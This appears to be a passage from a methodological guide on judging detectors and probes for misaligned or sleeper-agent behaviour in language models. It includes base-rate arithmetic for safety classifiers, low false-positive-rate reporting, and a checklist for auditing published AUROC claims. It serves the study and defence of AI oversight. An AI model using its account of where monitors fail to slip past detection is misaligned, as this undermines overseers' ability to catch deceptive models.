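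Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless prompts. ShieldGemma would catch about 300 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. Even with WildGuard, only 9% would be correct, which is a reason to look at false-positive rates below 1%.

The online post *PSA*, a response to Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, asks researchers working on detectors of misaligned behaviour to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. The argument comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC of about 0.5005. An attack that is very slightly better than guessing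 for everyone can have the same AUROC, but only the first attack is dangerous.

Estimating these rates requires many negatives. Llorente-Saguer had 750 benign prompts, so the seven or eight with the highest scores determine the 1% threshold. For one version of Qwen2.5, the difference-of-means probe caught 53%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 62%, while the interval for its AUROC ran from 0.952 to 0.969. A 0.1% rate can't be estimated from 750 negatives because it allows less than one false alarm, compared with ten for 10,000 negatives.

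### Questions for a published AUROC

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, and which shuffle tests it? | The claim names a concept, but the labels moved freely among all examples |
| Does the null's spread fit the number of examples? | A spread of 0.01 with 50 examples per class, and no mention of ties, pairs or strata |
| What received the label? | Thousands of replies come from a few dozen prompts, and the shuffle moved single replies |
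| Which choices used the test labels, and did every shuffle repeat them? | The paper reports the best layer, but the null's mean is 0.50 |
| How did the researcher set the sign? | No AUROC in any table is below 0.5 |
| How widely do random directions score? | The paper gives only their average |
| What does a detector score using only length, date, source or word counts? | The paper omits this baseline, or the baseline is well below 0.5 |
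| Where did the negatives come from? | They differ from the positives in source, period or processing |
| How many draws were there, and how many tests? | A p-value of exactly 0, or a correction that no result could have passed |
| What happened on signal-free data and with a planted signal? | The paper reports no such runs, or claims there is no signal without saying how weak a signal it could have found |
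| Does the evidence for beating chance rest on an interval? | The interval excludes 0.5, but there is no null |
| How many positives does the detector catch at a low false-positive rate? | The paper gives only the AUROC, or a rate at 0.1% from a few hundred negatives |
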